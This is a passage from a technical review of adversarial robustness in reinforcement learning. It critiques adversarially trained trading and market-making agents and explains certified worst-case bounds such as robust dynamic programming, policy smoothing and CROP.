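The adversary in the first column came from RA3-Q's own training, so RA3-Q's 0.93 is close to a training score. An adversary trained against RA2-Q would probably push its score below 0.53, but a newly trained adversary might also lower RA3-Q's score. The test reveals a weakness in RA2-Q, which scored only 0.53 even against an adversary trained on another agent, but it gives much less information about RA3-Q.

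Without an undisturbed result for either agent, we also can't tell whether RA3-Q is more robust or just better at trading. The closest substitute is a separate experiment in which RA2-Q traded alongside other learners that weren't trained to harm it. Its ratio was 1.03 alongside a copy of itself, and 0.80 and 0.78 alongside two related algorithms. Its 0.95 among random traders falls within this range, so there is no sign that they disturbed it. Gao and colleagues don't say how many random traders took part or how large their orders were. One of the related algorithms, RA2.1-Q, reached 2.22 alongside a copy of itself, by far the highest ratio in the paper, but it wasn't tested under either disturbance.

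The results also have no error bars. The following estimate is this reference's own calculation and doesn't appear in the paper. If each Sharpe ratio S came from 80 independent, normally distributed profits, its standard error would be approximately

√((1 + S²/2) / 80).

This gives a standard error of 0.18 for the gap between the agents under the adversary. The gap is 0.41, or about 2.3 standard errors, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. With zero-intelligence traders, the gap of 0.12 is only about 0.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. A gap that small would need roughly 900 experiments per agent, instead of 80, to reach two standard errors. RA2-Q's ratio is 0.43 lower with the adversary than with the zero-intelligence traders, while RA3-Q's is 0.13 lower. This suggests that the adversary hurts RA2-Q more, but the difference between the two drops is only 1.1 standard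 errors.

The paper doesn't say whether the assumption behind this calculation holds. All the experiments replay data for one stock, so many may share the same price movements. Comparing the agents run by run could make the gaps more certain if both faced identical conditions. But if all 80 experiments used a single trained copy of each agent, the calculation leaves out the variation between training runs, and the gaps are less certain than they seem.

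Finally, a replayed market hardly reacts to the agent. In *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019) describe the replay method that Gao and colleagues use. Balch's team placed single orders twice as large as the quantity available at the best price. In the replayed market, the price jumped and then drifted back towards its recorded path, because the historical orders kept arriving. In a simulated market of 100 zero-intelligence agents, the price settled at a new level. (These agents weren't purely random. Unlike Gode and Sunder's traders, they estimated the stock's value from noisy signals.) Balch and colleagues don't claim that either market is clearly more realistic, but they warn that a strategy refined on replayed data may do worse in a market that responds to it.

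### Runs that would settle the matter

| Run | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Both agents with no disturbance | Whether RA3-Q is more robust or only a better trader |
| New adversaries trained against each frozen agent, with equal budgets and several seeds | How far a dedicated opponent can lower each agent's score |
| RA2-Q retrained among random traders | Whether RA3-Q's training partner had to be an adversary |
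| Several training runs of each algorithm | Whether the gaps exceed the variation between runs |
| Other stocks and days, and a market that reacts | Whether the result extends beyond one recorded market |

The second row matters most, and it requires only the procedure for held-out adversaries. If a new adversary lowered RA3-Q to about 0.5 as well, most of RA3-Q's apparent advantage would have come from training against the adversary used to test it. Reporting average profits with the Sharpe ratios would also help, because an adversary can take away much of a trader's business without changing the ratio.

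### A market maker in a hostile market

Spooner and Savani (2020), in *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, gave the adversary control of market conditions instead of letting it trade. Their protagonist is a market maker, which offers to buy slightly below the current price and to sell slightly above it. It earns the difference, called the spread, when other traders accept both offers. Its main risk comes from inventory, because it loses money if it has bought more than it has sold and the price falls.

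They use a standard model from mathematical finance. At each step, the price changes by a steady drift b plus random noise. Traders accept an offer at distance δ from the price at a rate of

λ = A e^(−kδ),

where A is the rate at which orders arrive and k sets how quickly demand falls as the offer gets worse. With the usual values, A = 140 and k = 1.5, an offer 0.67 away from the price leads to about 50 trades in a session of 200 steps.

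Spooner and Savani trained market makers in three kinds of market. The fixed market has no drift and keeps A and k at their usual values. The random market draws b, A and k from set ranges at the start of each session, as in domain randomisation. In the strategic market, an adversary that can see the market maker's inventory picks all three values from the same ranges at every step. Comparing the random and strategic markets helps to isolate the benefit of a learning adversary, which the original RARL experiments didn't do, but the comparison is imperfect because the strategic adversary can also change the values during a session.

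For a game with only one step, they could work out the equilibrium. Let δ⁺ and δ⁻ be the distances of the buying and selling offers, λ⁺ and λ⁻ the expected trades on each side, H the inventory and b the price change over the step. The market maker's expected gain is

λ⁺(δ⁺ + b) + λ⁻(δ⁻ − b) + bH.

If the adversary controls only the drift, it pushes the price down as hard as it can when the market maker holds stock, and up when the market maker owes stock. The market maker's best offers are at distances 1/k − b for buying and 1/k + b for selling, so it becomes less eager to buy and more eager to sell when the price is falling. The printed theorem swaps the two signs, but the payoff formula gives the version here. The gain is linear in b and, within a certain range, concave in the two distances, so a standard minimax theorem guarantees a saddle point in which neither player randomises. A second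 theorem covers an adversary that controls all three values. This adversary chooses the drift in the same way and picks the lowest A and the highest k.

Neither theorem covers the full 200-step game, but the adversary that learned to control drift in that game followed the one-step solution. Spooner and Savani also froze each player in turn and trained the other against it. Neither player moved away from its existing policy, which Spooner and Savani take as evidence of an approximate equilibrium, though they give no figures for this check. If the training started from the existing policies, as their wording suggests, it could have missed a very different and more damaging strategy.

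The next table shows how each market maker performed across 100,000 sessions in the fixed market. The inventory penalty in the last two rows subtracts 0.01 times the squared inventory from the reward at every step.

| Training | Final wealth | Sharpe ratio | Standard deviation of final inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed market | 67.0 ± 12.0 | 5.57 | 7.55 |
| Random market | 66.7 ± 11.8 | 5.65 | 7.14 |
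| Adversary controls drift | 65.5 ± 6.9 | 9.51 | 2.14 |
| Adversary controls A | 66.9 ± 13.1 | 5.11 | 7.76 |
| Adversary controls k | 66.9 ± 12.7 | 5.27 | 7.92 |
| Adversary controls all three | 65.1 ± 6.7 | 9.78 | 1.94 |
| Fixed market, inventory penalty | 63.4 ± 6.8 | 9.36 | 1.45 |
| Random market, inventory penalty | 64.0 ± 6.7 | 9.54 | 1.31 |

(The formula that Spooner and Savani print divides by the variance, but their figures match division by the standard deviation.)

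Training against the full adversary reduced average wealth by about 3% and its standard deviation by 44%. The benefit came from the adversary's control of drift. At the usual settings, the market maker earns about 0.34 per step from its spread, while the strongest drift moves the price by 0.025 per step. The market maker can therefore expect a loss if it holds more than about 14 units, so it learns to keep its inventory small. An adversary that controls only A or k can only reduce trading, and market makers trained against it did no better than those trained in the fixed market. Spooner and Savani conclude that training against an adversary produces useful caution only if the adversary's powers are linked to sources of variance, such as inventory.

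A simple inventory penalty achieved nearly as much as adversarial training. With the penalty, a market maker trained in the random market had a Sharpe ratio of 9.54, slightly above the 9.51 from training against the drift adversary. The paper claims that the drift-trained market maker beat every earlier strategy on both profit and Sharpe ratio, but its Sharpe ratio was below that of the penalized market maker, and its average wealth was below that of the market maker trained in the fixed market. Adversarial training still spares the designer from choosing the size of a penalty, and it produces a market maker that offers customers a narrower spread (1.44 with the full adversary, compared with 1.60 with the penalty).

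These results describe performance under standard conditions, so they are weak evidence of robustness. When Spooner and Savani moved the market makers to the random market, the variance of wealth rose by 98% for those trained in the fixed market and by 86% for those trained in the random one. Average wealth did not change for the first group. They state that training against the drift adversary also improved results in the random and strategic markets, but they don't report the figures, so readers can't check the size of the improvement that matters most for robustness.

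Later studies changed what each player can do. According to *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* (2024), Gašperov and Kostanjčar introduced an adversary in 2021 that attacks the market maker's actions by shifting its quotes. *Robust Market Making* (2025) builds on Spooner and Savani's approach and lets the market maker decline to quote.

### An adversary that raised profits

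Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, asked whether a market maker can become robust without training against an adversary. Their adversary sets the rate at which orders arrive (between 300 and 500) and the volatility of the price (between 0.2 and 2.0). Agent A trained in the market this adversary controls. Agent B1 trained alongside an already trained copy of A, without the adversary.

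They then tested each agent alone, first in a fixed market with an order rate of 400 and a volatility of 1.1, and then in the adversary's market. A's average profit rose from 506 to 626, and B1's rose from 437 to 539. Wang and colleagues see B1's result as a sign that robustness can pass from one agent to another through training.

A simpler explanation is that more orders arrived. The number of steps without a trade fell from 27.0 to 16.9 for both agents, although they quoted different prices. Their profits rose by 23–24%, close to the 25% expected from raising the order rate from 400 to its maximum of 500. The adversary had trained to harm a fixed quoting rule, not A or B1. Its reward also counted the rule's inventory, so extra orders may have hurt the rule by building up that inventory. The fixed market was the harsher test for both agents, and since its settings lie within the adversary's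 ranges, A's worst-case profit is at most 506.

Agent A earned about 16% more than agent B1 in both markets. Wang and colleagues credit this to A's direct training against the adversary. But their simulator divides orders between agents according to how attractive their quotes are, so an agent trading alone receives almost all the orders, however poor its prices. It can therefore earn more by quoting further from the market price. A's quotes were about 18% further from the market price than B1's, which is enough to explain its higher profit.

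The Sharpe ratios barely changed between the two markets, but this probably reflects how they were calculated more than the agents' control of risk. Wang and colleagues, who take the similar ratios as evidence of good risk control, calculate them from the running total of profit during a session. A total that rises in a straight line from zero has a mean of half its final value and a standard deviation of its final value divided by √12, so its ratio is √3, or about 1.73, however much the trader earns. The ratios in the main comparisons are all close to this value, between 1.64 and 1.86.

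A third agent, B2, was a harder test for A. It trained against a frozen copy of A, received the negative of A's reward, and competed for the same orders. By offering better prices, it took 84% of the trades. A's average profit was 193 alongside B1 but only 81 alongside B2, or 16% of what it had earned alone. B1 kept 24% of its profit when B2 competed with it, although it is unclear from the paper whether B2 was retrained against B1. If it wasn't, B1 had the easier test. Still, these results give no evidence that A's training against changes in order flow and volatility prepared it for a hostile competitor. Although A lost 84% of its profit when competing with B2, its Sharpe ratio fell only from 1.75 to 1.64.

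## Proving a bound on the worst case

Training more adversaries can only lower the upper bound on a protagonist's worst-case return. A lower bound, which no adversary in the perturbation class can push the return below, requires a proof. The H-infinity gain provides such a bound for linear systems, and the linear-quadratic analysis of co-training depends on it, but most agents need a different kind of proof.

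### Robust dynamic programming

Dynamic programming finds the best policy for a Markov decision process by computing the value of each state, which is the return the agent can expect from there if it acts as well as possible. The computation uses transition probabilities, which in practice are estimates. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, replaces each estimate with a set P(s, a) of every next-state distribution that the designer considers possible after action a in state s. Nilim and El Ghaoui independently studied the same problem, starting from aircraft routing, and both papers appeared in journals in 2005.

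The value of a state then satisfies the robust Bellman equation,

V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of E_p[r + γV(s′)],

where E_p is the expected value when p determines the next state s′. The minimisation represents an imagined adversary, often called nature, that picks the most harmful distribution in the set.

Suppose a risky action leads to a state worth 10 with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, and otherwise to a state worth 0. A safe action leads to a state worth 8, and there is no immediate reward or discounting. At the best single estimate of the probability, 0.85, the risky action is worth 8.5, so ordinary dynamic programming chooses it. In the worst case, the probability is 0.7 and the risky action is worth only 7. Robust dynamic programming therefore chooses the safe action and gives the current state a value of 8.

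A program can find V by starting with any guess and repeatedly applying the equation to every state. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ at 0.9, 44 passes reduce it by a factor of at least 100. The resulting policy solves the max-min problem for the chosen sets, and it doesn't need to randomise.

Iyengar also shows how to build the sets from data. If the agent has tried an action n times, P(s, a) contains every distribution whose KL divergence from the observed frequencies is below a threshold proportional to 1/n. If the risky action succeeded in 85 of 100 trials, the 95% confidence set runs from about 0.78 to 0.92, so its worst-case value is 7.8 and the safe action is still the robust choice. With 850 successes in 1,000 trials, the lower end rises to about 0.83, and the risky action becomes the robust choice. But the 95% applies to each set separately, so in a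 problem with 1,000 state-action pairs, about 50 of the sets would exclude the true distribution.

### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation gives the correct worst case only if nature's choice in one state never limits its choice in another. This assumption is called rectangularity because nature can combine any distribution from one state's set with any distribution from another's, just as a point in a rectangle can combine any horizontal coordinate with any vertical one.

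Real uncertainty is often linked across steps, which rectangularity ignores. Suppose a drone flies out and back in a steady wind, with the same payoffs as before on each leg. A wind that helps on the way out hurts on the way back, so the risky action succeeds with probability q on the first leg and 1.65 − q on the second, where q lies between 0.7 and 0.9. Taking the risk on both legs is worth 10q + 10(1.65 − q) = 16.5 whatever the wind, while playing safe on both is worth 16. But rectangularity allows the worst case to be chosen separately for each leg, as if the wind could reverse halfway. The risky legs then have worst-case values of 7 and 7.5, so the drone plays safe on both. Its guarantee of 16 is valid, but lower than the 16.5 it could have guaranteed by taking the risk on both legs. For this kind of reason, Iyengar warns that rectangularity isn't always appropriate.

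Rectangularity also lets nature choose a new distribution each time the agent returns to the same state. Iyengar proves that this freedom doesn't change the worst case of a policy that always treats a state the same way. However, if the probabilities are unknown but fixed, an agent may do better by learning them as it goes, and the equation doesn't account for this.

### Adding noise to obtain a certificate

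Robust dynamic programming stores a value for every state, which is impossible when the agent observes camera images or joint angles. In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) prove a bound for such agents without analysing the network or the environment. Their agent adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each observation before choosing an action. If an adversary's changes to the observations are small compared with σ, the agent's inputs have nearly the same distribution as they would without an attack, so the results can't be very different.

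The adversary may change any observation by any amount, as long as the square root of the sum of all squared changes over the episode is at most B. It can also react to everything that has happened so far. If the noisy agent reaches a given score with probability at least p when nobody attacks it, then under any such attack it reaches that score with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With p = 0.95, the guaranteed probability is 74% when B equals σ, 36% when B is 2σ and 9% when B is 3σ.

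The main step of the proof shows that, in the worst possible environment, an adversary that reacts to events can do no more harm than one that uses its whole budget to change a single number in the first observation. Applying the formula to every possible score then gives a lower bound on the average return. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) computes that bound by direct optimisation instead.

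Kumar and colleagues estimated p from 10,000 episodes, with 95% confidence. Even success in all of them would show only that p is at least about 0.9997, so the guaranteed probability falls below one half when B exceeds about 3.4σ. More noise would allow a larger B, but too much prevents the agent from doing its task.

On a pole-balancing task and a version of the video game Pong that ends after one goal, the smoothed agents' guaranteed average score under any attack was higher than undefended agents' average score under an actual attack. The smoothed agents also scored much higher under attack than the guarantee required. Kumar and colleagues can't tell whether the bound is loose or their attack was weak. They do construct a case in which the agent does exactly as badly as the bound allows, which shows that the formula can't be improved without assumptions about the environment.

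For a full game of Pong, played to 21 goals, the certificate was useless. The proof must also hold in environments where one early mistake ruins everything that follows, whereas a mistake in Pong rarely leads to more than one lost goal. An adversary needs about √21, or 4.6, times the budget to disturb 21 rounds as strongly as one. Certifying against that larger budget would require 4.6 times as much noise, which the agent can't tolerate.

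### Certifying single actions

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, also certify agents that choose the action with the highest estimated value. They average each action's estimate over many noisy copies of the observation. If q₁ and q₂ are the two highest averages, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent's choice stays the same for any false observation within a distance of

(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)).

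For averages of 0.8 and 0.6, this distance is 0.29σ. Raising σ increases the distance directly but also tends to bring the averages closer together, which shrinks it, so the best σ depends on the task. On Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, some agents still performed well with σ at 1.0, while on Pong a σ between 0.01 and 0.03 suited almost all the training methods.

Wu, Li and colleagues turn these distances into a bound on the return. They list every action that an adversary limited to ε per observation could cause in each state, then search the resulting runs for the lowest return. This requires a deterministic environment, and the number of runs can grow exponentially. Two possible actions at each of 100 steps would give 2¹⁰⁰ runs. The search is practical only when most actions are certified or many runs can be ruled out early. On Pong, it gave a useful bound only for small σ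 and small ε.

For the agents with the best certificates, the lower bound equalled the return under an actual attack over a wide range of ε. The worst case is known exactly there, because the attack gives an upper bound on it and the search gives a lower bound. Some other agents had the same returns under attack but very different certificates, a difference that attacks alone wouldn't have revealed.

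The CROP paper also gives bounds that don't need the search. One of them subtracts

√(2/π) × (J_max − J_min) × ε√H / σ

from the smoothed agent's average return, where H is the number of steps and J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest possible returns. With 100 steps, the subtracted term exceeds the entire range of returns once ε is more than about an eighth of σ. A bound on the median is tighter. When ε√H equals σ, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the returns without one.

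### Robustness from random actions

Maximum-entropy training, as in SAC, adds a bonus for randomness, α times the policy's entropy, to the agent's reward. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves that this bonus provides some robustness without an adversary in training.

Their first result concerns an adversary that changes the rewards. Suppose an agent makes one choice between two actions with rewards of 2 and 1, and the adversary can lower the reward of action a by d(a), subject to

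log(e^d(1) + e^d(2)) ≤ 1.

A negative d raises the reward. If the agent always picks the first action, the adversary can lower the agent's reward to almost 1. With α = 1, maximum-entropy training leads the agent to pick the first action 73% of the time. The adversary then does best by making both rewards 1.31, so the agent is guaranteed 1.31. The agent averages 1.73 instead of 2 in the original task, but the adversary no longer has a single action to target.

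Their second result covers changed dynamics, but the agent has to train on a different, more pessimistic reward:

(1/T) log r + entropy of the next state,

where T is the number of steps and r must be positive. The logarithm gives low rewards more weight. For example, an agent that receives 1 on half its steps and 9 on the other half averages 5, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 3. If the agent reaches a maximum-entropy objective of J with this substitute reward, then T × e^J is a lower bound on its total of original reward and entropy under any dynamics in a certain set. The set grows as the policy becomes more random.

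This guarantee is hard to use directly. The entropy of the next state is difficult to estimate unless it is the same everywhere, and the set of dynamics depends on the finished policy, so the designer can't choose it in advance. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that this set differs from those used in H-infinity control and in robust dynamic programming with KL limits, and that maximum-entropy agents may not be robust to those sets.

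Their experiments are more encouraging. On tasks with changed body masses, maximum-entropy training with a large α did at least as well as Tessler and colleagues' takeover and blending methods. In another test, a robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search algorithm chose the most harmful way it could find to move the hole. Only the maximum-entropy agent still succeeded when the hole moved by 1.5 or 2 cm, having learned many routes to the hole where the ordinary agent had learned one.

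### Games with uncertain dynamics

Zhou and Wei (2026), in *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation*, combine a strategic opponent with uncertain dynamics. In their game, the protagonist maximises the return while the opponent and nature both minimise it. If the players choose actions a and b, the robust Bellman equation becomes

Q(s, a, b) = r + min over p in P(s, a, b) of E_p[V(s′)],

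where V(s′) is the value of the zero-sum game that the players face in the next state. The players can randomise.

The learner has to estimate this worst case from runs in the ordinary environment, using a chosen family of functions instead of a table. To see more of the game, it sometimes makes one player switch to a best response against the other. The theory assumes that

- applying the equation to a function in the family produces another function in the family;
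- a second family of functions can approximate nature's worst choices;
- the data cover the states that nature's worst choices lead to;
- the learner can solve the small game in each state almost exactly.

Under these and some further conditions, the total regret over K episodes grows roughly in proportion to √K. Regret is the value of the game minus the return of the policies played, both under nature's worst-case choices. The average regret per episode shrinks like 1/√K, so halving the bound on it takes four times as many episodes. The general theorem assumes some of the required error limits, which Zhou and Wei derive for a class of linear models. In that class, if coverage comes only from the best-response episodes, total regret grows like K^(2/3) instead, and halving the bound on the average takes eight times as many episodes.

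Zhou and Wei state that low regret doesn't guarantee low exploitability. The protagonist in the earlier matching-pennies example, whose opponent played badly, would have a regret of −1.97 even though its exploitability is 6.0. To bound exploitability, the theory would also have to bound how much each player could gain by changing its policy while the other player's stayed fixed.

The experiments use small artificial games. In the main one, over ten paired runs, the robust method had a return of 0.239, compared with 0.230 for a baseline. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.001 to 0.018, so the improvement is modest at best.

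### The class, the model and the scale

Each of these proofs covers only its own class of perturbation. A smoothing certificate for false observations gives no guarantee against a shove or an icy floor, even if the adversary's budget is small.

The proofs also depend on a model. Robust dynamic programming needs sets that contain the true transition probabilities. Smoothing requires no equations for the environment, but its success rate p is usually measured in a simulator. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time in simulation but only 90% on the real robot, the guarantee at B = σ is 61% instead of 74%. Measuring p over thousands of episodes on the real robot would fix this, but people use simulators to avoid running that many.

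Scale is often the hardest limit on these guarantees. In the attacks by Zhang and colleagues on the simulated hopper, the adversary could shift every reading by up to 0.075 on a normalised scale. The hopper observes 11 numbers at each of up to 1,000 steps, so an adversary that always uses its full limit uses a total budget of 0.075 × √11,000, or about 7.9. Even the 74% guarantee would then require noise with a standard deviation of 7.9, nearly eight times the normal spread of the readings, which is too noisy for any hopper to stay upright.
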